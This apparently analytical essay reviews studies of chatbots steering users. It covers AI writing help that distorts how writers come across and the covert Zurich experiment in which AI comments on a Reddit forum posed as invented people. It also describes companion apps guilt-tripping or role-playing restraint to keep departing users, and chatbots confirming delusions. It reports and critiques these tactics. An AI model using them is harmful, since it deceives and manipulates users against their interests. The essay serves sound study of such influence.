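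Around 10,000 other people, who did not know that an AI was involved, read the paragraphs and rated the writers on scales from 0 to 100. With AI, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics, 7.8 points more confident, and 23.4 points more informative. They also seemed less angry, more optimistic, better educated and richer. The changes were largest when the AI had only a number or bullet points to work from, but they appeared even when it had the writer's full paragraph and was supposed to improve it.

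Writers welcomed some of these changes. Asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their writing seem clearer, they gave an average rating of 81 out of 100. The average was 35 for making their politics seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did this.

Röttger and colleagues call all of these changes distortions, but the term may not fit every one. They compared the AI's paragraph with the writer's own, which is not a perfect record of what the writer thinks. Someone with firm views who writes hesitantly may seem less sure than they are, and the AI's version could correct that. The change in how educated or rich people appeared is harder to defend. The study looked at how readers saw the writers and did not test whether writing with AI changed the writers' own views.

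People can accept a slanted paragraph as their own partly because of how they check it. In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, writers asked themselves whether they agreed with each sentence. A writer can agree with every sentence of a slanted text without noticing which arguments are missing or how the whole will sound to a stranger. A shift of four or five points on a 100-point scale, averaged over thousands of readers, is also hard for a writer to spot in a single paragraph. Good prose can make the suggestions more convincing too. One interviewed writer began to believe them because they sounded like the work of somebody who knew the subject.

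Another possibility is that people don't know what AI does to their writing. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 669 writers. Some saw a disclaimer, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly.

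The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept the changes. That seems right about the general risk, which the disclaimers described, but the disclaimers didn't show people how readers would see the specific paragraph they were considering. A writer could believe the warning, reread the text, find nothing she disagreed with, and keep it.

In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues had the AI produce several versions of a paragraph and used software to pick the one whose political position should seem closest to the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but it also made the writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable, and the share who preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The results suggest that writers face a trade-off, because they dislike seeming extreme but like seeming sure of themselves, and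 the same wording apparently creates both impressions.

AI writing help also affects readers. In a game with real money, people entrusted 1.6 pence more, out of 20, to the writer of an AI-assisted paragraph. In another experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. Both effects were larger when the AI had changed more about how the writer came across. These readers never used the chatbot, so they had no reason to wonder whether it was influencing them.

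### Does a disliked chatbot have less influence?

The flattering advisers and the writing assistants were popular, but *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a chatbot can also influence people who don't like or trust it. In the study, 360 people in the EU and the UK talked for three minutes to a chatbot called Alex, which collected donations for an invented wildlife charity. Each of Alex's eight versions was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The optimistic versions told success stories, while the pessimistic ones were told never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. All eight could make up realistic data and stories.

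Afterwards, participants divided a virtual €10 between the wildlife charity and another they had named as their favourite. Those who had talked to a pessimistic Alex felt worse, felt less affinity with the cause, and considered the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. Yet they tended to give the wildlife charity slightly more.

The extra money is weak evidence of persuasion, because the difference was marginal and Alex's personality as a whole had no effect on donations. Participants also couldn't keep the €10, so the task measured which charity they favoured rather than how generous they were. The study does show that trust can drop clearly without donations falling.

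Yet people who trusted Alex more, or thought it more competent, donated more. Both findings can be true. Within each version, trusting people may give more than sceptical ones. The pessimistic version can still make everybody less trusting and raise as much money, if something else about it, such as the distress it causes, makes up for the lost trust. Genç and colleagues suspect that negative feelings of this kind increase compliance. The same reasoning explains the results on advice in conflicts, where people who saw the adviser as objective were more easily swayed, but telling people that it was an AI lowered their trust without reducing its influence.

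Trust is therefore a poor guide to which of two chatbots has more influence, though it may indicate which users are more open to influence. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, for example, the neutral agent and the simple manipulative agent got almost the same helpfulness ratings for emotional problems (87.1% and 86.4%), but users made harmful choices more than three times as often with the manipulative one. A company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed this difference in harmful choices.

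People can also recognise a chatbot's manner without noticing how it affects them. Before the main study, Genç and colleagues asked a separate group of 193 people to describe Alex. Of these, 89% correctly identified it as optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. The main study measured trust, closeness, empathy and mood, but not whether participants thought Alex's pessimism had affected their donation.

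### Finding out afterwards

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and knew or could guess that an AI was involved. This was not true of the members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. In April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for several months. The researchers had told the moderators only after the experiment was over.

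In some comments, the AI invented a life story, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first inferred the target user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI's comments won deltas several times as often as human comments typically did, and that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written them.

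That silence is weaker evidence than it seems. The forum's rules forbade members from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, so those who had doubts had a reason to keep quiet. The researchers also did not survey the people they had tried to persuade, so the number who suspected something is unknown.

In their announcement, the moderators objected first to the lack of consent. They wrote that people came to the forum to talk to other people, not to have researchers experiment on them. They called the experiment psychological manipulation and objected to its use of false identities and of members' personal details to target them. The researchers had also broken the forum's rule requiring users to disclose AI-written comments. The moderators rejected the argument that the research was too important to do any other way, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from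 the same forum without experimenting on its members.

The researchers replied that the study would not have worked if people had known about it, that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but considered the risk of harm small. The moderators disagreed and asked the university to block publication, and the researchers later decided not to publish.

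Hardly any of the moderators' objections depended on whether the AI's arguments were good. A member persuaded by sound arguments might still resent that the rape victim who made them didn't exist, or that software had gone through her old posts to choose them. We can't tell from the announcement how many members felt this way, or whether any who had awarded a delta went back to their old opinion.

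## When do people welcome a push from a chatbot, and when do they resist it?

The moderators of r/changemyview objected to steering that nobody had asked for, but people sometimes ask for it. Someone who wants to eat better or save money may want a chatbot to talk her out of buying a burger or a new television, yet still be annoyed when it tries.

### Asking for a strict coach

In *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, Meywirth, Janson and Söllner interviewed eight people aged 25 to 34 who were interested in using an LLM to improve their fitness or diet. Each saw a sample dialogue in which ChatGPT acted as a coach and used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that gets people to state their own reasons for change.

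One of the eight participants wanted a "very strict" coach who would push them a bit. Others preferred encouragement or dry instructions. All eight thought autonomy was important. They wanted the coach to respect their wishes and not bring up problems that didn't matter to them. One saw nothing wrong with an occasional soft drink and did not want "a paternalistic attitude" about it. Participants also liked being able to change the coach's tone, even from one day to the next, and wanted the option to turn off notifications.

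People can want both strictness and autonomy without contradicting themselves, because a strict coach can hold them to a goal they have chosen. A lecture about soft drinks is different because it adds a new goal that they didn't choose. But the participants had only seen a sample dialogue, so they were guessing how they would react to a strict coach after a long day at work.

### Orders, suggestions and staged slips

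*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how 158 people in the United States reacted when a chatbot corrected them. Each participant imagined two situations, one that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society. In one, for example, they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat more healthily, but now planned to have a large fast-food meal. They told the chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds.

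The direct chatbot told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third pretended to let its opinion slip and then corrected itself, saying "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean" before suggesting a watering can. Participants rated the messages on a seven-point scale and described in their own words how the advice had affected their intention.

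| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Answers that described a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Staged slip | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% |

Anger was low on average even with the direct chatbot, but some participants showed clear reactance. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct", and another did not want "a technological parent". People also seemed more willing to take advice about their own lives than about their duties to others. The advice had no effect on intention in 47% of the answers about society and 32% of those about personal matters. One participant thought the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

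Some people found the polite chatbot bland and expected to forget what it had told them. The staged slips were livelier and reminded some participants of a sarcastic friend. One participant did not want to disappoint the chatbot "even though it is a robot". Others felt shamed or thought the chatbot was rude. The slips were also slightly dishonest, since the researchers had instructed the model to make them.

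The polite chatbot may have done better partly because it gave reasons. In the examples Cox and colleagues print, the direct messages only give orders, while the polite ones mention benefits such as better health or a smaller carbon footprint, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from tone. Participants also stated their intentions for imagined situations, so the study did not test whether they would act on them.

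### Feeling guided towards greener delivery

A chatbot can also nudge people without correcting them. In *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, Rüger, Janssen and colleagues asked 110 students to imagine buying a hoodie online. A chatbot at the checkout offered standard delivery or a more sustainable option. For some students, the chatbot had preselected the sustainable option (a default nudge). Others read that 76% of customers had chosen it (a social-proof nudge).

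Students who saw the default rated their likelihood of choosing standard delivery at 4.48 on a six-point scale, against 3.66 for those who saw the social proof. The social-proof group also agreed more strongly that the chatbot had guided their decision (3.89 against 3.06). Students who felt more guided were less likely to choose standard delivery. In the study's statistical model, this feeling accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the two nudges (0.19 of 0.82 points).

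Rüger and colleagues call this feeling "perceived manipulation" and conclude that it helped the social-proof nudge work. That would be surprising, since people who feel manipulated usually resist. But the students rated only one statement, about feeling guided, and people can feel guided by advice they welcome. They also answered both questions after seeing the nudge, so some may have leaned towards the greener option first and then concluded that the chatbot had guided them.

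The study had no group without a nudge, so it cannot show whether either nudge made people's preferences greener. It also put the default at a disadvantage, because defaults work largely by giving the preselected option to people who do nothing, and these students had to state a preference while looking at a screenshot.

### Expecting to mind a nudge

People may object to nudges more in theory than in practice. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, tested this without a chatbot. They asked people taking a five-minute online survey whether they would do a version five minutes longer for no extra pay. Some participants only imagined this choice and predicted how autonomous they would feel, while others made it and reported how autonomous they felt.

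In the first experiment, 451 people imagined the choice. Those who saw a nudge expected to feel slightly less autonomous (3.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.96 without a nudge), but the difference could be due to chance. In the second, 454 people actually made the choice. Preselecting the longer version led more people to take it, yet they felt no less autonomous than people who chose without a nudge.

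The third experiment had 1,322 participants and also varied whether the researchers explained the nudge. People who imagined the choice expected the preselected option to reduce their autonomy, but only if they had read the explanation. People who actually chose felt equally autonomous with or without the nudge, and the explanation made no difference.

An earlier set of studies by the same team, *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, suggests that people object less to a preselected box than to being influenced without noticing. When an explanation mentioned that people are usually unaware of nudges, participants expected a default to make them feel less autonomous. When the researchers left out that sentence, the expected loss of autonomy was no longer statistically clear.

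Other researchers have found a similar gap. *Experiencing default nudges* (Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström, 2024) reports three experiments with 2,083 people, in which defaults led participants to make more choices that benefited others. *How Do People Evaluate Default Nudges?* (Michaelsen and Sunstein, 2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that people are somewhat cautious about defaults in surveys but less so when they meet them in a real choice. People who have made such a choice generally do not think that the default harmed their autonomy or satisfaction.

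Surveys that ask people to imagine a chatbot nudging them may therefore overestimate how much they would mind. But people may not tolerate every kind of steering. Participants in Wachner's experiments risked only five minutes of their time, and they were nudged by a preselected box, whereas a chatbot can answer their objections and use what they have told it about their fears.

Disclosure may also protect users less than it seems to. Michaelsen's thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*, reports that telling people about a nudge did not change how likely they were to follow it. Designers can take this as a reason to be open, since disclosure does not make the nudge less effective. But it also means that disclosure did not make people harder to steer, though some of them may not have wanted to resist.

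### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People in the nudge experiments had not yet made up their minds, but someone who says goodbye to a chatbot has already decided to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. An app can easily recognise a goodbye and use that moment to try to keep the user.

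The researchers then examined six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye by hand. Manipulative replies were most common on PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%), followed by Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; the share across all six apps was 31%.

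On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may have been written to be possessive. We therefore can't tell from the audit whether a clingy reply came from the company's instructions, the character's description or the model's training. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

Ignoring the goodbye was the rarest of the researchers' six tactics and made up 3% of the manipulative replies. The researchers tested the other five on 1,161 adults in the United States, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral or a manipulative reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how much it would make them want to stop using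 the app.

| Tactic | Part of the reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the reply | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggesting it is too early to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt by the user's absence | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
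| Demanding an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics. All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. People stayed longest after the hint, for an average of 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell.

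### Why staying longer is not consent

The researchers tested whether enjoyment, guilt, curiosity or anger explained why people stayed after these replies. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain it, but curiosity did when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages, but not why they stayed longer, which fits a short burst of protest. A company that measured only time and messages might still conclude that people liked the replies.

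The researchers read 250 conversations in which people answered a chatbot's manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite (43%), and one offered to come back "maybe after 8:00 pm EST" even though the chatbot, Jessie, had just role-played grabbing them by the arm. Others were less polite, and one wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The app would count all of these messages as engagement, although most of the senders were trying to end the conversation.

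The best argument that users consent to the push comes from those who answered the hint. All of them showed curiosity, often by asking a question such as "Sure what is it?", and nobody forced them to ask. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

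But these people agreed to stay before they knew whether Jessie had anything worth hearing. If the hint was only a way to keep them there, they agreed on a false premise. Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. People who say goodbye have already refused to stay, and a companion that responds by trying again to keep them makes them refuse a second time.

The experiments may not show how people feel when they want to leave. The software told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have been ready to stop. That would help explain why they stayed, but not why those who got a manipulative reply stayed longer than those who got a neutral one.

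Unlike the needy and restraining replies, the hint did not make people more inclined to abandon the app or warn others about it. De Freitas and colleagues think people may not notice the tactic. But people rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, which suggests that they can notice it and not mind it much. Similarly, some participants in the scenario interviews preferred flattery even after they recognised it.

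### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Companion apps annoyed people by trying to keep them, but some ChatGPT users were angry because OpenAI took away a model they wanted to keep using. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, but it retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

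OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o went further than a nudge, because it took away an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest against the removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate.

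Lai tested whether the loss of choice turned personal grievances into claims about rights. Such claims appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 15% of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief and attachment did not follow this pattern. Lai interprets the results as consistent with reactance. But people who believe a company has violated their rights will naturally describe its decision as forced, so their wording may reflect how they argued more than what made them angry.

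The protest was soon about more than access to one model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had an LLM classify them. Among posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46%, access to GPT-4o in 42%, and more control over which model they used in 20%. These figures are provisional, because Wu has not yet checked how reliably the LLM classified the demands. Both studies also searched for the protesters' hashtag, so their results don't cover users who were content with the change.

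OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only partly for safety reasons. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made the model too flattering, and it listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes. But when OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January, it said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only to paying users but seems to have included all users in the calculation.

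Some critics see the protest itself as evidence of a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A product can create the attachment that later makes people defend it, but that doesn't justify dismissing every objection. A designer who had built a business around GPT-4o's style could object to losing the model without notice even if she felt nothing for it.

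### Moving sensitive chats to another model

OpenAI's safety reason for rerouting conversations is clearer. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend more time working through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

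By the end of the month, users had noticed that GPT-4o's replies had changed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that each switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

"Emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. Someone talking about a breakup might not need protection, yet a different model might answer her even though she had chosen GPT-4o and may have paid to do so. Turley's statement suggests that she had to ask to be sure which model was answering. In Wu's study, 21% of the posts with a specific demand opposed changes to the model's behaviour, including rerouting.

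Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* describes a wider update that OpenAI made with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. The update included rerouting, easier access to crisis lines and reminders to take breaks. If unsafe replies fell that far, some users in serious trouble probably got better answers. But the figure measures the chatbot's replies, not what happened to the people who read them. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI could have achieved the same improvement by telling users about each switch.

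A person in a crisis may not be able to choose a model well, which is a good reason to limit her choice for a while. That reason is weaker for people who aren't in crisis but whose messages sound emotional. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the complaint. In its January announcement, the company promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and more freedom for adults, but it still retired GPT-4o.

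### What makes a push welcome

No experiment has tested all these kinds of steering against one another, so comparisons between them are rough. Sharing the user's goal helps a chatbot, but people may still resist its push. The chatbot in Cox's scenarios defended a plan the person had already made, and its orders still made some people want to do the opposite. The people who wanted a coach were willing to be pushed only on subjects they had chosen.

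For people to welcome a push, refusing it also has to be easy. Participants in Wachner's experiments could undo the preselected option with a click. Users of GPT-4o had no way to reverse its removal, which helps to explain why they framed their protests as a matter of rights. Leaving a companion app also takes only a click, but many people felt they had to be polite first.

Disclosure seems to matter mainly when it reveals something people have reason to object to. Explaining a harmless default did not make people feel less free. But when readers in the e-book experiment learned that the chatbot had been selling to them, some gave up the books they had chosen. People may not much mind being influenced in general but still object when they learn whose interests the influence served.

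Users are much worse at telling who benefits while the steering is happening. The hint at the end of a companion chat served the app and caused hardly any resentment, whereas rerouting was meant to protect users and made many of them angry. Tone probably explains part of this, since people tolerate a gentle push more readily. But a company that wants to keep users talking can be gentle too, so a pleasant tone is weak evidence that users should go along with a push.

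## Why do many regular users say chatbots give them more control?

Many people who use chatbots every day say this gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues heard this repeatedly in their study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). However, some users complained that OpenAI had taken a choice away from them when it withdrew GPT-4o.

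When users of Day, the companion chatbot with hidden goals, talked about control, they meant who was leading the conversation. Beacock and colleagues were interested in people's general sense of being capable, and they define agency as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world around you. Someone can let a chatbot lead every conversation and still feel better able to run her life.

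### Visiting daily users

The researchers collected their material between April and June 2025. Participants first recorded short videos about three notable experiences with a chatbot. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours each in their homes and offices, and often looked through participants' recent chats with them. In each city, four participants also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, and another four gave a follow-up interview. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of the 51 participants.

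Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the study, and Google employees wrote the paper with researchers from the consultancy Gemic. Google makes the chatbot Gemini, so it benefits if people believe that chatbots empower their users. The paper raises serious doubts about that conclusion, which is reassuring, but the choice of participants still favours it. Apart from the friends and relatives, all participants had to be daily users already, which excluded people who had tried a chatbot and given up, perhaps because it made them feel less capable.

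Participants described five kinds of gain. All the names are pseudonyms.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete particular tasks | Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT recognised a part he could not name |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar discusses philosophy with a chatbot to structure his thoughts |
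| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela uses one to regain her judgment when she is angry |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy gets a personality profile from someone's LinkedIn page and rehearses an interview with it |
| Structural | Find a way through institutions | Koh, whose son is autistic, learned enough to test what clinicians know |

Most participants reported more than one kind of gain, and structural gains were the least common. Some thought the chatbot helped mainly by saving time. Valerie, who works in budgeting, could now take two-hour lunches with her colleagues. Others thought it gave them confidence. Sheilagh, a musician early in her career, said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth."

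Greater confidence is harder to interpret than extra free time. In the experiments on quarrels, an approving chatbot made people surer that they were right, whether or not they were. Sheilagh's chatbot may praise her music however good it is. The praise could still help her if it keeps her practising, but feeling more capable doesn't show that she has become a better musician.

Some participants credited chatbots with very large changes. Angela said hers had helped her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Charmaine, in Singapore, had used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings, and believed this had earned her more respect from male colleagues and higher pay. These are the participants' own explanations. Friends and relatives could help the researchers spot exaggeration, but nobody could say what would have happened without the chatbot.

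### Why errors seldom changed their habits

Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it. She said the same technology had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult, and that this mattered more to her than one failure.

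A medical student called Sal took investment advice from a chatbot and found out only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. This did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he explained.

Beacock and colleagues contrast this with theories from the 1980s about trust in machines, which held that people need a machine to be reliable before they depend on it, trust it more as it keeps performing well, and withdraw their trust when it fails. The participants were often enthusiastic from the start and judged the chatbot mainly by how capable it made them feel. They changed their habits only when an error outweighed that feeling.

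This may be sensible when errors do little harm. Teddy, a salesman, said he would accept a small chance of a wrong answer as long as the consequences were minor. Rhonda's case is more striking because her error could have had serious consequences. But the study included only daily users, so anyone who quit over a failed presentation would not have qualified. It shows that people can forgive serious mistakes, but not how many do.

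People can also weigh only the errors they notice. A missing presentation was hard for Rhonda to overlook, but chatbots could present wrong results so convincingly that Dagmar, a lawyer in Berlin, struggled to tell them from correct ones.

### Larger gains in less stable lives

People whose daily lives were unpredictable reported the largest gains in control. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She called her chatbot her "nutritionist", her "advisor" and her "big sister", and said that her former best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests, used AI for paperwork, lesson planning and looking things up. He found it useful but did not think it had changed what he could do with his life.

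Beacock and colleagues suggest that people in unstable circumstances use chatbots for more parts of their lives, including sensitive ones, and hope for more in return. This is plausible because someone without an adviser gains more from a chatbot than someone who already has several advisers. But people like Angela may also have fewer friends to tell them when the chatbot is wrong. We can't tell from the study whether these users benefit more or are more willing to credit the chatbot with whatever goes well.

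Self-confidence mattered too. Lila, who assumed that whatever ChatGPT wrote would be better than her own version, kept revising work emails with it, then blamed herself for the wasted time. When ChatGPT got stuck on one of Teddy's tasks, he switched to DeepSeek. Isaac, who works in the semiconductor industry, reported no gain in agency because he had felt in control of his life long before he used AI.

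### Feeling capable and worrying about it

Participants who felt more capable often worried about losing abilities. Travis loved using AI to analyse data, but when he had to do a simple sum, he resisted the urge to ask a chatbot and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Valerie feared AI might become "too convenient" for her to keep improving herself. Uli, who relied on chatbots for emotional support after a medical diagnosis, thought he could become dependent on them. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also associated dependence on AI with losing abilities and confidence.

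Most of Beacock's participants were also sceptical about what AI would do to society, and few felt they could influence it. "I can't stop it," said Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany. Even so, they did not plan to change how they used AI.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives some idea of how often such worries come to mind. It draws on a much larger set of interviews, with 80,508 people in 159 countries. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, which asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Other Claude-based programs then sorted the answers into categories.

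In the interviews, 21.9% of people worried about losing autonomy and agency, fewer than worried about unreliability (26.7%) or jobs and the economy (22.3%). 16.3% mentioned cognitive atrophy, which covers losing skills or thinking less critically. Many people named several worries, so these percentages overlap.

The 21.9% includes people who worried about AI making decisions without oversight or institutions forcing people to use AI, so not all of them felt that a chatbot had reduced their own autonomy. The interviewer also asked whether AI could be *developed* in ways that went against what people valued, which invites thoughts about the future. Some answers were more personal, such as that of a student in Japan who said of the limits on using AI, "it feels like Claude is drawing the line". However, people had to think of the worry themselves, and more would probably have agreed with it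 if the interviewer had suggested it.

The interviewees had also chosen to use Claude and to accept the invitation. They described their hopes before their fears, and some may have been reluctant to criticise Claude while talking to it. All this probably made their answers more favourable. Even so, some interviewees, like Travis, worried about something they found useful. People who valued AI's emotional support were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

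Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains may be illusory, or that AI may raise people's confidence without giving them new skills or material benefits. Even if a gain is real, a person's abilities could weaken later if she keeps handing over the same judgment. Their study lasted a few months and did not measure skills, so it cannot show which of these happened to whom.

### What the conversations contain

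*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 instead of interviewing people. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask an AI to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents her position and she submits it anyway, her action conflicts with her values, even though she understands the plan and still cares about the forest.

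A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows. That control creates a potential for harm, even if most patients are well served.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

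| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

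Severe cases were rare, partly because people use Claude for so much technical work. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential. The share was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The potential also rose with the user's vulnerability, which the researchers define as distressing circumstances such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or isolation. In the ethnography, however, people with unstable lives reported the largest gains. The two studies covered different people and mostly different chatbots, so it is unclear whether the same users tend to have both experiences. But a company should not conclude from an enthusiastic account that someone like Angela is safe.

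Users usually asked for the guidance, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction. This is only partly convincing, because asking "am I wrong?" invites an opinion rather than automatic agreement. If Claude agrees too readily, it steers the user even though she started the conversation.

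### Good ratings and later regret

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether they concerned beliefs, values or actions. This fits the experiments on flattery and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), in which people who discussed their opinions with a more objective AI were less satisfied with it.

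Some people returned to their conversation with Claude after acting on it. In the main sample, a model found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Many of these people had sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These quotes may not be exact, because the researchers read only model-written summaries to protect users' privacy.

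Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments received fewer thumbs up than average. This is partly because the model used regret as one of the signs when selecting cases, so someone who sent Claude's message and was glad she did would not have counted. The low ratings therefore don't establish that people like this kind of help until they use it.

The pattern was different for distorted beliefs. The model found signs of them in 0.048% of conversations, and in the rated sample these conversations still received more thumbs up than average. Some users accepted conspiracy theories, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret. Their satisfaction may have been a sign that they had been convinced of something false.

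### What a classifier cannot establish

A classifier, the program that sorts the conversations, processes only their text, so it can't determine what a user valued beforehand, whether she sent the message, or what she would have done without Claude. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. If a user regretted her decision a month later and told a friend instead of Claude, the data would not include her regret.

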